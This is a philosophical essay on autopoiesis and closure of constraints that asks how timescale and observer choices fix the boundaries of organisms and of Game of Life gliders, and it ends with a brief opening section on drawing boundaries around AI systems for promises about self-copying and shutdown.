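Proponents of the extended view can't rely on necessity alone, or the sun would be part of every plant. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (Corris, 2020) quotes Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton's remark that an operationally closed system can still need conditions that don't belong to it. The extended view is more plausible if it includes only processes that the organism both needs and sustains. A plant needs sunlight but does nothing to keep the sun shining, whereas the inflow of oxygen to the bubble would soon stop if the insect stopped breathing.

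Villalobos and Razeto-Barry can accept all the facts about the bubble and the worm and still deny that a process is part of an organism just because the organism needs and sustains it. In slides from 2016, Virgo gives a further reason to count such processes as part of the organism. Enactivists hold that life and mind are alike, so if mind extends beyond the body, he argues, we need an extended approach to life as well. But this argument will persuade only people who already accept both premises, and it gives no independent evidence about where the worm ends. Which processes belong to the network is a matter of fact once we have decided which relations count, so the dispute is about that decision.

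### Components from outside

Components taken in from the environment cause the reverse problem, because they are inside the barrier but the organism did not make them. Hernández and Vecchi point out that no organism produces everything it consists of. Mammals, for example, can't make all the amino acids in their proteins and have to get some from food. If autopoiesis required a system to produce all its components, no organism would be autopoietic.

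Some theorists have therefore required only that a system make all its own catalysts. Hernández and Vecchi object that organisms can outsource these too. Mitochondria, which provide most of the usable energy in our cells, descend from bacteria and still have some genes of their own, but they import most of their proteins from the surrounding cell. So a mitochondrion doesn't meet the requirement by itself, but this is weaker evidence against the requirement in general, because the cell as a whole still makes those proteins.

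Outsourcing to the surroundings can also change what belongs to the production network. Hernández and Vecchi imagine an organism that makes a component through a cycle of four reactions. When it starts to absorb a ready-made ingredient, it can skip one of them, leaving three in the cycle. Similarly, b in the broth removed two reactions from the toy cell's smallest closed set.

The marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which can kill a pure culture within hours. It survives in the ocean because other microbes remove the peroxide from the water. Hernández and Vecchi deny that *Prochlorococcus* and its helpers together form one individual. The helpers don't need *Prochlorococcus*, and their contribution is still put to use in each *Prochlorococcus* cell.

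This seems right, but it depends on choosing mutual dependence as the criterion. If peroxide-free water counts as a supply, *Prochlorococcus* runs a closed set of its own. If it doesn't, the smallest closed set that contains *Prochlorococcus* also contains the helpers, but the helpers form a closed set without *Prochlorococcus*. One individual would then be inside a larger one, and only a helper could be both a closed set and a free-living cell. Requiring mutual dependence avoids this result and still lets us say that *Prochlorococcus* can't live without the helpers.

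Hernández and Vecchi find the extended view more convincing when the dependence runs both ways. The single-celled organism *Paulinella chromatophora* contains two photosynthetic bodies called chromatophores, which descend from a bacterium that an ancestor took in. The chromatophores can't reproduce alone and import proteins that the host makes, while the host lives on the products of their photosynthesis. Judging by either the network or the outer membrane, host and chromatophores now seem to be one organism, though each chromatophore still has a membrane that once marked the edge of a separate organism.

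Hernández and Vecchi place such partnerships on a scale from loose associations, such as that of *Prochlorococcus*, to fully merged organisms. They argue that the more two partners' systems of control merge, the more sense it makes to treat the partnership as the individual. This fits the biology better than a strict division, but it means that closure can't always provide a sharp boundary, and anyone counting organisms must decide how much merging makes the partners one organism.

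The green sea slug *Elysia chlorotica* lies somewhere in the middle of this scale. It feeds on an alga, digests most of it, and keeps the alga's chloroplasts, which can go on working in the slug's gut cells for months. The chloroplasts are inside the slug's skin and even inside its cells, so on the barrier criterion they are part of the slug. They capture energy from light, but the slug didn't make them and can't pass them on to its young, which have to eat the alga to get their own.

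## How the choice of timescale changes the boundary

Someone who watched one of these sea slugs for a week could treat its chloroplasts as a fixed part of the animal. Someone who followed the species for several generations would have to explain where the chloroplasts came from, and so would have to include the alga. The slugs are the same in both cases, but each observer uses a different window, the stretch of time over which they ask what a system has to make to keep going.

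*A Tale of Two Principles* (Guénin-Carlut, 2026) takes a similar point from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and illustrates it with a pendulum. If the string is a metre long, each swing there and back takes about two seconds, and anyone timing a few swings can treat the string as given. But friction may slowly fray the string until it breaks, so a description that covers a long enough period has to include the fraying.

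The parts of a cell wear out, and the cell replaces many of them. If we observe the cell for much less time than a component lasts, the component hardly changes and looks like a condition under which the cell's processes run. If we observe the cell for much longer than that, the component will be gone by the end unless something remakes it. The list of things the cell has to make never gets shorter as the observation time grows, because whatever fails within an hour also fails within a day.

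A longer time window can add reactions to the closed set, and this can move the boundary. Suppose the toy cell secretes an enzyme, X, that lasts about a week, and sits in a broth of a and p that already contains plenty of X. Over an hour, the surroundings supply X, so the E, M and b reactions form a closed set without the reaction that makes X. Over a month, the existing X will disappear, so the closed set has to include all four reactions.

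### How long the parts last

Messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which a cell builds a protein, is one of the cell's shortest-lived components. In 2002 Jonathan Bernstein and colleagues found that about four fifths of the messenger RNAs in *E. coli* had half-lives between three and eight minutes. In 2011 Björn Schwanhäusser and colleagues found median half-lives of about 9 hours for messenger RNA and 46 hours for proteins in cultured mouse cells. If a component has a half-life of h and is not replaced, the fraction left after a window T is 2^(−T/h).

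Red blood cells don't follow this formula, because the body removes them mostly in order of age. They last about 115 days on average in a healthy person, with a range of 70 to 140, according to *Mechanical Stimulation of Red Blood Cells Aging*. If the body makes them at a steady rate, it removes about 6 per cent of them each week.

Tooth enamel lasts longest. The cells that make it are gone by the time the tooth comes through the gum, so an adult can't grow more. In 2005 Kirsty Spalding and colleagues used the permanence of enamel to estimate when people were born. Nuclear tests had raised the amount of radioactive carbon in the air during the 1950s and early 1960s, and the carbon in a tooth's enamel still matched the air of the years when the enamel formed.

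The table gives the share of each component that would be gone by the end of each window if nothing replaced it. One minute is roughly how long a red cell takes to travel once round the body, according to *Cell-mediated nanoparticle delivery systems*, a review of ways to carry drugs in the blood.

| Component | One minute | One week | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA in *E. coli* (half-life of 5 minutes) | 13% | All | All |
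| Messenger RNA in a mouse cell (9 hours) | 0.1% | All | All |
| Protein in a mouse cell (46 hours) | 0.03% | 92% | All |
| Human red blood cells (average life of 115 days) | 0.0006% | 6% | All |
| Human tooth enamel | None | None | None, apart from wear |

These are typical values, and the range is wide. Some proteins last only minutes, while some in the lens of the human eye last a lifetime.

### Is a red blood cell a self-producing unit?

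A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus, so it has no DNA from which to copy new messenger RNA. Whether it counts as a self-producing unit depends partly on the timescale over which it is observed.

During one trip round the body, almost nothing in a red blood cell needs replacing. Over an afternoon, the cell has to renew its ATP, the molecule that powers its other processes, several times, which it does itself by breaking down glucose. Pumps in the membrane use the ATP to push sodium out, and without them water would enter the cell until it burst. The cell renews everything that runs down in an afternoon, so it maintains itself on this timescale.

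Even over an afternoon, a mature red cell doesn't meet Maturana and Varela's criteria, because the fifth step of their key requires a unity to produce the components of its boundary. The cell can't build membrane lipids from scratch, and its membrane comes from a precursor cell in the bone marrow. The key makes an exception for permanent participants only in its sixth step, which covers the other components, so the membrane isn't exempt even if it doesn't need making within the afternoon. Over a short window, a cell can maintain itself more easily because it has less to renew, but an observer has more difficulty seeing it produce a boundary.

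Over several weeks, the red cell's proteins matter too, and biologists disagree about whether it can replace them. On the traditional view, repeated in *Recover aged/damaged erythrocytes and prevent them from aging* (2026), the cell can neither make nor repair proteins, so its components dwindle until the end of its life. But *Emerging concepts in the molecular cell biology and functions of mammalian erythrocytes* (2025) reviews evidence that mature red cells contain RNA, working ribosomes (which build proteins), and machinery for breaking proteins down.

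The lifespan of red blood cells suggests that they make protein. Oxygen keeps damaging a cell's proteins and neighbouring cells don't make haemoglobin, so a cell that works for 115 days would seem to need to make its own. But the damage might build up until the body removes the cell, so the RNA and ribosomes are better evidence. Even if the cell makes proteins, it has to use messenger RNA inherited from its precursor, which it can't replace when it decays.

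The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi considers the most general feature of life to be that a cell regenerates, from within its own boundary, all the components its metabolism uses up. On the traditional view, a red blood cell does this over an afternoon but not over a month. If the newer evidence is right, it may do so for somewhat longer.

Over a year, the body replaces its red cells about three times. It makes about 2.4 million a second, which, with a lifespan of 115 days, gives a standing population of about 24 trillion. *The Relationship between Erythrocytes and Diabetes Mellitus* describes how the hormone erythropoietin controls production in the marrow, while the spleen and liver break down old cells. The kidneys release more of the hormone when they are short of oxygen, which red cells carry to them. At this timescale, the body is the self-producing unit and a red cell is one of its replaceable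 parts.

### Closure of constraints

We could give each component its own timescale instead of choosing one for the whole system. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio do this in a theory of biological organization that distinguishes processes from constraints. Processes are changes to matter and energy in an organism, such as chemical reactions. A constraint affects a process without being used up in it, as a blood vessel does when it directs the flow of oxygen.

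Formally, as Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define it, C is a constraint on a process A → B at timescale τ if and only if two conditions hold:

1. At timescale τ, what happens to B when C influences the process differs from what happens without C.
2. At timescale τ, the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same through the process.

An enzyme satisfies both conditions for being a constraint at the timescale of the reaction it speeds up. At shorter timescales it changes as it binds to the raw material and then lets go, and at longer timescales it decays. It is therefore a constraint at one timescale and a product at another, and Montévil and Mossio use this to connect the two roles. In their account, one constraint depends on another if the second governs a process that makes or repairs something the first needs to work. The dependence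 is direct if the second constraint governs the last step in making what the first needs.

A set of constraints is closed if each constraint depends directly on another in the set and another in the set depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not be divisible into two closed sets. Without this condition, two bacteria at opposite ends of a flask would count as a single system.

For example, ribosomes join amino acids into the proteins that help assemble new ribosomes. The ribosome and the helper protein each stay the same while they act, and each depends directly on the other, so the pair is closed if we treat all the helpers as one constraint. Suppose building a helper takes 20 seconds and assembling a ribosome takes 120 seconds, which is plausible for a fast-growing bacterium. The helper then acts at a timescale 100 seconds longer than the one at which it is made, while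 the ribosome acts at a timescale 100 seconds shorter than the one at which it is made.

These differences cancel because the two constraints form a loop. Each timescale appears once as the time a constraint takes to act and once as the time taken to make the next constraint, so the differences in any single loop add up to zero. Unless all the timescales are equal, at least one constraint has to act on a slower process than the one that produces it, and at least one on a faster process. Montévil and Mossio conclude that closure always spans several timescales. They say a description of an adult mammal has to cover timescales from fractions of a second, for nerve signals, to a large part of the animal's life, for the upkeep of bone.

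The theory also gives a reason to treat red cells as parts of the animal. Montévil and Mossio argue that a single cell in an animal usually isn't a constraint on the animal's processes, because its effect is negligible and the relevant structure persists only at the scale of many cells. Losing one red cell in 24 trillion makes no measurable difference to the oxygen supply. The supply does depend on the whole population, which stays much the same as individual cells are replaced. Most cells in an animal form closed systems of their own, nested within the animal's. A mature red cell seems to be an exception, because its proteins depend on constraints it left behind in the marrow.

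### Where the choice goes

Montévil and Mossio define the timescale τ as the pace of a process, not how long someone watches it, which leaves the observer with one less choice. A bacterium might digest lactose for a month, but the relevant timescale is how long it takes to digest a given amount. Two biologists who agree on the process should get the same answer when they measure it.

Observers still have to agree on the process. Montévil and Mossio acknowledge in their footnotes that the transport of oxygen could mean its journey round the whole body or its passage through one stretch of a blood vessel. The choice makes little difference here, because the vessel wall outlasts both. The choice matters more when it changes which constraints depend directly on each other.

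Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks rely on each other, but the group's dependence on hunting is presumably indirect, because other processes follow the hunt before anyone benefits from it. The group is therefore not a closed system in the strict sense. But if we described everything from the chase to the meal as one process, with a timescale of a day instead of an hour or two, hunting and cooking would govern the same process, and the group's dependence on hunting would look direct. Montévil and Mossio allow processes to be grouped this way, and concede that the example needs a more detailed description.

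A biologist who links several timescales chooses a list of processes instead of a time window. This is an improvement, because the biologist can defend the list by saying what each process does, whereas choosing a window of a week rather than a month may have no justification beyond convenience. But a boundary drawn this way is still frame-relative.

### Spores and dried animals

Dormant organisms raise the question of whether a living system has to produce itself all the time. When *Bacillus* bacteria run out of food, they can form spores, which contain very little ATP and show almost no metabolism. Spores can survive for years and start growing again within minutes or hours of meeting nutrients. A tardigrade, an animal less than a millimetre long, can lose nearly all its water and curl into a dry barrel with no detectable metabolism, then recover when it gets wet. Cold can have a similar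 effect. In 2016 Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues reported reviving tardigrades from Antarctic moss kept frozen for 30 years.

Maturana and Varela write that if the processes in an autopoietic machine stop, "the relations of production vanish", that a living system keeps its identity through uninterrupted autopoiesis, and that losing autopoiesis is death. Taken literally, this means that a fully dormant tardigrade is dead and that wetting it creates a new animal. This is hard to believe, because the new animal would have the same cells in the same arrangement.

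They could reply that the processes never stop completely and only become too slow to measure. That may be true of some spores, but it makes the claim that a spore is alive depend on a few leftover reactions, when the spore can grow again because its parts are intact.

A better reply is that "uninterrupted" was never meant to exclude every pause. Even an active bacterium doesn't make every protein all the time, and it may make a rare one only a few times before it divides. These pauses do no harm because they are short compared with the time the existing copies last. Drying and freezing slow decay as well as production, so ten years may be a short pause for a dry tardigrade, while an hour would be a long one for a growing bacterium that depends on messenger RNAs lasting five minutes.

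Dormant organisms such as spores survive because their parts last for years without replacement, but this doesn't show that they are producing themselves in the meantime. The parts of a quartz crystal also last for years. Unlike the crystal, a spore would resume production in suitable conditions, but Maturana and Varela's definition covers only what a system is currently doing.

Closure of constraints has a similar difficulty. During dormancy, the spore's enzymes affect almost no processes, so they fail the first condition for being constraints. Montévil and Mossio allow for functions that come and go, such as the heartbeat, by claiming that any stretch of an organism's life above a minimum duration will show closure. A heart beats about once a second, so its pauses are easy to include. But the length of a spore's dormancy depends on when food arrives, and no fixed minimum would cover every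 case. One could say that closure belongs to the bacterium's whole life cycle, but then it may take decades to observe.

### All or nothing

Maturana and Varela base their claim that nothing can be partly autopoietic on the idea of a topological unity (p. 94). A system's organization either has formed a unity in space or hasn't, so they conclude that an autopoietic system can't come into being gradually.

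The 1974 computer model gives some support to the view that a living system sets its own boundary, because a chain of links grows gradually but closes into a ring all at once. However, the ring opens again whenever one of its links decays. If we required a closed ring at every instant, the cell would cease to exist at each gap and return at each repair. Anyone who says that the same cell persists throughout is judging it over a period longer than a repair takes.

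The length of the time window can change when we judge that a developing red cell can no longer sustain protein production. The precursor in the marrow expels its nucleus and becomes a reticulocyte, an immature red cell that still has ribosomes. According to *A semi-mechanistic population pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model to assess downstream drug-target effects on erythropoiesis*, this stage lasts about four days, and the cell makes haemoglobin during the early part of it. With a window of an hour, the cell sustains production until its messenger RNA and ribosomes are gone. With a window of a month, it loses that ability as soon as it expels its nucleus, because it can no longer replace its messenger RNA. Both tests have a yes-or-no answer, but the answer changes on different days.

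So a definition can be all-or-nothing on every time window without giving a single moment at which autopoiesis begins or ends. Maturana and Varela could insist that one window is correct, but the passage on page 94 doesn't mention time or give a way to choose a window.

Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) question the all-or-nothing view in a footnote to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*. They suggest that the capacity to use a past and a future, which they think appears with life, might emerge gradually as systems become "more alive". They mention that many kinds of chemical pathway show forms of learning. Maturana and Varela could accept the suggestion and still reply that learning is not autopoiesis.

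Montévil and Mossio say that closure is normally either present or absent, but they also propose a graded measure of the tendency to closure for organisms that depend on each other. One enlarges a region of space and counts the dependencies between constraints inside it. The count should rise quickly as the region grows to include a whole cell, then level off just outside. They conjecture that the tendency is stronger in a single-celled organism such as an amoeba than in a cell of an animal's body, and weaker in a film of bacteria than in one bacterium. The measure includes spatial scale but not time. Counting only the dependencies that take effect within an hour would give a lower total, and perhaps a different boundary, than counting those that take effect within a month.

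### The system's own rates

Someone who thinks the system sets its own boundary can reply that the timescales also belong to the system. The observer does not decide that a messenger RNA in *E. coli* lasts five minutes or that a red blood cell lasts four months. If these rates determine which time windows matter, the observer's choice of window does no more harm than choosing a ruler suited to the object being measured.

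The defence works well for a growing bacterium. Before it divides, it has to make enough of every component for two cells, including long-lived ones such as its DNA. Extending the window beyond a full cycle of growth and division therefore adds nothing to the list of things the cell has to make. The bacterium's own cycle is a reason to choose a window of that length. Similarly, the glider, a moving pattern in a computer simulation called the Game of Life, has a natural period because it regains its shape every four steps.

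A gap between rates can serve the same purpose. In a red cell, the ATP runs down within hours and most proteins last for weeks, so observers who chose different windows between half a day and a few days would roughly agree about what the cell has to renew. When lifetimes are spread evenly from minutes to decades, there is no such range, and lengthening the window always adds something that has to be renewed.

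The timescale can also be too long. Montévil and Mossio (2020), in *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, argue that an organism's identity is bounded because it tends to stop meeting any specific set of criteria as time passes, especially across generations. No individual mouse produces itself over a thousand years, though a lineage of mice does. An organism's lifespan therefore sets an upper limit on the timescale, and its slowest repairs set a lower one.

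But measured rates can support conflicting timescales. A red cell has one natural window of about a day, over which it maintains itself, and another of several months, over which the body maintains it. The rates don't show which window determines where the living unit ends. A doctor checking whether a transfused cell will survive the night needs the shorter window, while one treating anaemia needs the longer one.

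Tooth enamel raises the same problem within a single component. Adult enamel constrains chewing because it affects how food breaks up, but the cells that made it are gone. On the strict definition, a constraint lies outside the system if nothing else in the system produces or repairs it, so the enamel would be part of the environment. On a timescale of hours, however, acid from food dissolves a little mineral from the surface and saliva puts some back. The salivary glands therefore help to maintain the surface of the enamel, which would bring it back inside the system, although nothing replaces the enamel underneath.

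## The glider in the Game of Life as a worked case

Biologists who disagree about where an organism ends may also disagree about the facts. In the Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, anyone can write down the whole state of a small world and work out by hand what happens next. Two people who still disagree about where a pattern ends must therefore be counting different things as part of it.

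The world is a grid of squares, each live or dead. Players usually call the squares cells, but "square" avoids confusion with living cells. Every square has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the squares update at the same time in each step. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live square dies. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and any other dead square stays dead.

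The glider is a pattern of five live squares, marked # below:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At each step, three of the glider's five live squares survive, two die, and two dead squares come alive. After two steps the shape is a mirror image of the original. After four steps it returns to its original shape, one square further down and one to the right. By then every square that was live at the start has died, so the pattern has outlasted all its original live squares.

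A glider can appear without anyone drawing it. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* follows the density of gliders from random starting grids and explains how it changes through their creation, persistence and destruction. Conway invented the rules, but a computer running them in an empty room would still produce gliders, so gliders satisfy the existence claim.

### From squares to processes

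Barry McMullin wrote about applying autopoietic theory to the Game of Life in The Observer (1993), an electronic forum that Whitaker edited. The most detailed work comes from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, who first examined the glider in these terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

Beer treats live and dead squares as two kinds of component, like two kinds of molecule. A process takes in a square and its eight neighbours and produces the state of the middle square at the next step. There are four kinds of process, because a dead square can come alive or stay dead, and a live square can die or stay alive. One process enables another if the square it produces is among the nine that the other takes in at the next step.

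The simplest example is the block, a two-by-two group of live squares. Each has three live neighbours and stays live, and no dead square nearby has more than two, so nothing changes. If we count the four live squares and the twelve dead ones around them, the block has 16 processes. Each one enables itself and the processes next to it, which gives 100 links.

Beer counts every dead neighbour of a live square as part of the glider. According to Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis that Beer supervised, this is because the live squares alone don't enclose anything, so no part of them could serve as a boundary. The dead squares keep the live ones out of direct contact with the surroundings and take part in the processes that keep live squares live, as the membrane of a living cell does for its contents.

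By this rule the glider consists of 22 squares. Five are live, one is a dead square in the middle, and the other 16 are dead squares that form a ring. Changing any square outside the 22 has no effect on what the five live squares do at the next step, but changing a square in the ring may affect at least one of them.

The processes in the ring are harder to describe, because some of their raw materials lie outside the glider. At step 0 in the diagram, the dead square below the middle of the bottom row has three live neighbours. It comes alive only if its three neighbours outside the glider are all dead, since a fourth live neighbour would keep it dead. Beer calls this a partial process, meaning one that leaves the state of some squares open. Every new live square in a glider comes from a partial process in the ring, so it can form only if particular squares outside the glider are dead.

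### Rebuilding the glider from its network

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul set out the glider's whole network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. A glider has two shapes, each of which can face four ways and have a mirror image. That makes 16 arrangements of 22 squares each, or 352 processes in all. In 32 of these processes, the product never goes into another of the glider's processes, and Beer and his colleagues call these products waste.

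The network records which process enables which, but not where anything is on the grid. Beer and colleagues recover the layout by fitting the processes together like a jigsaw. Each link fixes the position of one process relative to another, and a program joins pieces that share a process until no more will fit. This produces exactly the 16 arrangements, each with its complete ring.

This is a good demonstration that relations between processes can determine a shape in space. It is weaker evidence that the ring is the glider's own boundary, because the network included the dead squares from the start. A network built from a different list of components would have given the program different pieces.

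From the network, Beer and his colleagues derive six classes of surroundings that a glider can survive, four for one of its shapes and two for the other. All other surroundings destroy it. For each shape, one class has the same effect as empty surroundings, and the rest leave the glider with a different orientation or position. In all, there are 48 possible transitions from one arrangement to another.

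In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer had already found the same transitions by checking the glider's response to every possible disturbance. This method and deduction from the network both use the same components and rules, and their results agree, as the frame claim predicts.

Gliders are fragile. Beer and his colleagues counted the ways of filling in the 56 squares nearest to a glider, and by their figures only about one in 800 lets it last another step. Predicting whether it will last requires looking at squares that can't affect the glider for two steps, because it is about to move and some of its new squares will come from outside its present ring. If "the system" meant everything that determines whether the glider lasts, it would extend well beyond the ring.

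For small grids, *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) describes the glider's surroundings in the same way as the glider. Beer works out how the glider responds to the rest of the grid and how the rest of the grid responds to the glider, then finds every life a glider could lead under both sets of constraints. The line between the glider and its surroundings is the same from either side, but Beer has to draw it before he can work out either set of responses.

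### Which patterns are closed

Gaul counts a pattern as closed if its arrangements lead back to one another and every process in an arrangement gets at least some of its raw material from the previous arrangement. The block meets both conditions easily, since it has only one arrangement and all its processes enable one another.

The blinker is a row of three live squares. The middle one has two live neighbours and survives, the two ends have one each and die, and the dead squares on either side of the middle have three each and come alive. So the row turns from horizontal to vertical and back. Together with its dead neighbours, it fills a three-by-five rectangle that also turns.

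Whether all of the blinker is closed depends on which surroundings we allow. In an empty grid, six of its 15 squares lie outside the rectangle it occupied one step earlier and will occupy one step later. Nothing in the blinker sets their state, and they don't contribute to its next arrangement. Gaul calls such a network degenerate because it doesn't specify the whole boundary. But in other surroundings, nearby live squares can make the blinker reappear to one side, and some of the six squares then contribute to the next arrangement. If we include these sideways moves, all 30 processes, 15 for each orientation, belong to the closed network.

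The glider is closed apart from its waste processes. Removing them leaves 320 of its 352 processes. Gaul argues that this removal makes no difference, because the remaining processes still imply the missing squares.

Three live squares in an L shape are not closed. Each has two live neighbours and survives, while the empty corner has three and comes alive. The result is a block, which never turns back into an L by itself, so the L depends on something else to make it.

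But a block that loses a corner also becomes an L. Someone who requires all four live squares at every step will say that the damage destroyed the block and a new one formed a step later, while someone who allows one step for repairs will say that the same block survived. In *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, Gaul discusses a similar case, in which a larger block can briefly gain two live squares and then lose them. He calls the set of forms that count as the block "partially observer dependent" because someone has to decide how long a recovery may take.

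### Larger neighbourhoods

Gaul's thesis extends the method to *Larger than Life*, a family of games that includes Conway's. In one of these games, Bosco's rule, a square's state depends on the 121 squares in the 11-by-11 area around it. A dead square comes alive if 34 to 45 of them are live, and a live square stays live if 34 to 58 are, counting itself. The game has a six-by-six block, a seven-by-five blinker, and moving patterns called bugs. Since influence travels up to five squares in a step, the ring of dead squares has to be five squares wide.

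One of these bugs cycles through four arrangements in four steps, none a rotation or mirror image of another, and its network has 1,539 processes. The glider's mirror images all belong to one network because suitable surroundings can turn one into another. For the bug, Gaul considers only the arrangements it goes through in an empty grid, and these form a separate network for each of its eight orientations. He notes that one could instead treat all eight as a single disconnected network. Whether a bug and its mirror image are the same kind of thing is therefore a decision, even though every square is known.

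Gaul then shrinks the squares until the grid becomes a continuous surface. On this surface, a line or a scattering of points has no area, so adding or removing it usually makes no difference to what happens next. He treats two boundaries that differ only by such a set as equivalent. He offers evidence, but not a proof, that the networks of the grid patterns approach those of the continuous patterns.

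Gaul says the observer helps define the glider's network. Watching a glider cross an empty grid reveals only four of its 16 arrangements, and those observations fit both a small network and the full one. He says the observer has to add something, such as the rule that mirror images count. He also says that the network, once defined, determines every arrangement the glider can have. He takes the correct network to be the one that is most useful and meets the standards of the scientists who use it.

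That last step goes further than the examples require. Usefulness may explain why somebody wants the full network instead of the smaller one, but it doesn't affect whether one process enables another. Leaving out a link in either network would be a mistake, however convenient.

### Changing the frame

Counting only live squares gives a glider of five squares with no enclosure and leaves its network of processes incomplete. The glider keeps three live squares at each step and loses two, and the processes centred on live squares do not account for the two new ones. The blinker has the same problem, since it loses two of its three live squares. The block keeps all four, so it alone could pass for a self-maintaining pattern of live squares, and then only if we treat the dead squares around it as a condition that the surroundings supply.

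Gaul gives another reason for including the dead squares. If a glider were only five live squares in a certain arrangement, a grid in which every square is live would be full of overlapping gliders. But at the next step every square in that grid would die, because each has eight live neighbours. The pattern that can travel across a grid needs dead squares in the right places as well as live ones.

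The glider's boundary also depends on the time span considered. At a single step the glider occupies 22 squares. Over a full cycle of four steps, 30 different squares belong to it at some point, and 14 belong to it throughout. An observer who wanted a fixed territory for the glider could choose either the 30 squares or the 14, while one who wanted its shape at a given moment would use the 22.

The necessary width of the ring also depends on how many steps we consider. One layer of dead squares protects the present live squares from outside influence for one step. Including every square that could affect those positions within two steps requires a second layer, which brings the total to 46 squares, live and dead. For four steps the total is 118.

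| What we count | Block | Blinker | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live squares | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Live squares and their dead neighbours, at one step | 16 | 15 | 22 |
| Squares included at some point in a full cycle | 16 | 21 | 30 |
| Squares included throughout a full cycle | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Squares that can affect the live positions within four steps | 100 | 99 | 118 |

In the Game of Life, one step has a good claim to be the interval used to fix the ring, because nothing happens in less time. Real chemistry has no such smallest step to settle the matter for a living cell. Even in the game, though, one step is too short to show that there is a glider. An observer has to follow the pattern for two steps to see it return as a mirror image and for four to see it return in its original orientation, so recognizing the glider takes longer than the single step that best fixes the ring.

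The choice of what counts as production has the largest effect on which patterns qualify as autopoietic. Beer and Gaul count every update as production, including those that leave a square unchanged. On this view, a live square that stays live is a new product at each step, made from the previous states of that square and its eight neighbors.

If production instead means only bringing a dead square to life, the block produces nothing. The blinker keeps producing its ends but never its middle square, which is always live. Only the glider produces all its live squares, which it remakes within four steps. But the ring consists of dead squares, which nothing produces under this rule. So the glider would count as producing its live parts and still fail the requirement in the six-point key that a unity produce its own boundary.

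A stricter version of Beer's rule would accept a square only if a process centred inside the pattern set its state. The block still passes, but the blinker in an empty grid fails for the reason Gaul gives. As the glider moves into new squares, processes centred outside it set the state of four squares in its ring at one step and two at the next. All of these squares are dead and were dead before the glider arrived. Gaul avoids this problem by requiring only that each process get some of its raw material from the previous arrangement.

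Counting every update also has a drawback. In an empty patch of grid, every dead square stays dead because its neighbours are dead, and it helps to keep them dead in turn. The patch is a closed network of processes that maintains itself, although nobody would call it an individual. Gaul excludes such cases by requiring at least one live square. The restriction is sensible, but it comes from the person applying the definition, not from the idea of closure.

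### A program as the observer

A computer program can be the observer that applies these criteria, with the advantage that someone has to write down every choice. A logic gate built inside the game is a good test because it contains gliders and also does something that only makes sense to somebody reading it. Ghassaei (2020) describes the gate's parts, which are "guns" that produce streams of moving patterns and collisions that have useful outcomes.

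A designer can build a gate that turns each signal into its opposite by aiming a gun's stream of gliders across an incoming stream. Where the incoming stream has a glider, it collides with one from the gun and, if the designer has timed the streams correctly, both disappear, leaving a gap in the outgoing stream. Where the incoming stream has a gap, the gun's glider passes through and joins the outgoing stream.

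A program could search for self-maintaining unities by taking each connected patch of live squares and their dead neighbours, running the game forward, and reporting any patch that returns to its earlier form, even if it has moved. The results depend on how many steps it runs. With a limit of one step it would report blocks, with two it would add blinkers, and with four it would add gliders. The gun that Bill Gosper discovered takes 30 steps to repeat, so a program that stops at four would not report it.

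Even with a longer limit, the program wouldn't report the whole gate as one unity, because Gaul's definition requires a single connected region. Successive gliders from Gosper's gun are seven or eight squares apart along the diagonal, and their rings don't touch.

A second program could check one place in each stream and record 1 for a glider and 0 for a gap. It would report a gate without tracking the gliders' boundaries. Unlike the first program's output, its report depends on a convention about whether a glider or a gap counts as 1. A gate that sends out a glider only when both incoming streams have one is an AND gate if a glider counts as 1, but the same pattern on the grid is an OR gate if a gap does.

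Both programs can be correct about the same grid, and both depend on a choice of convention. But the first can make errors that changing the convention would not fix. If it reports that an L returns to its own form after two steps, we can check the grid and see that it doesn't. The gate's logical function, by contrast, depends on who is reading it, as do the inputs and outputs of Stafford Beer's car.

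### Whether anything is produced

Many people will feel that this analysis leaves out something important, because a glider doesn't make anything. A square that comes alive has only changed state, like a bulb being switched on. No material moves with the glider, and nothing enters or leaves it. Gaul notes that in 2002 Maturana himself came to hold that autopoiesis could exist only among molecules.

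Gaul accepts that this chemistry is very different from ours. A single square takes part in several processes at once, and no component lasts longer than one step. He replies that a process's inputs and outputs still have a definite relation, and that this is enough to call it a process of production. He also points out that the original definition refers to the space in which the components exist but does not require that space to be physical.

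The reply works for the question of boundaries. In the game we can say exactly what would have happened if one square had been different, so the claim that one process enables another is as factual as any claim about an enzyme. Lack of matter doesn't explain why the frames above disagree, since similar disagreements arose over red blood cells and the bubble of a diving insect.

The glider works less well as a case for the claim that it is a minimal version of a living thing. A bacterium stops producing itself when its supplies run out, but a glider in an empty grid needs no supplies. Its surroundings can destroy it, but the rules alone keep it going for as long as the computer runs. Maturana and Varela tied life to autopoiesis in physical space, so someone could accept that the glider's network is closed, and even call it autopoietic, without having to say that the glider is alive.

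## What follows for drawing boundaries around AI systems

Someone who applies autopoiesis to an AI system may hope to find a boundary that designers and users do not simply stipulate. Suppose a company promises that its AI assistant will never copy itself and that staff can always switch it off. The value of the promise depends on what "itself" and "it" refer to. If the company can decide this as it goes along, it can call a second copy a backup, or switch off one process while another carries on the same work. The company could not do this if the assistant's own operation determined the boundary.

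### Safety as respect for boundaries

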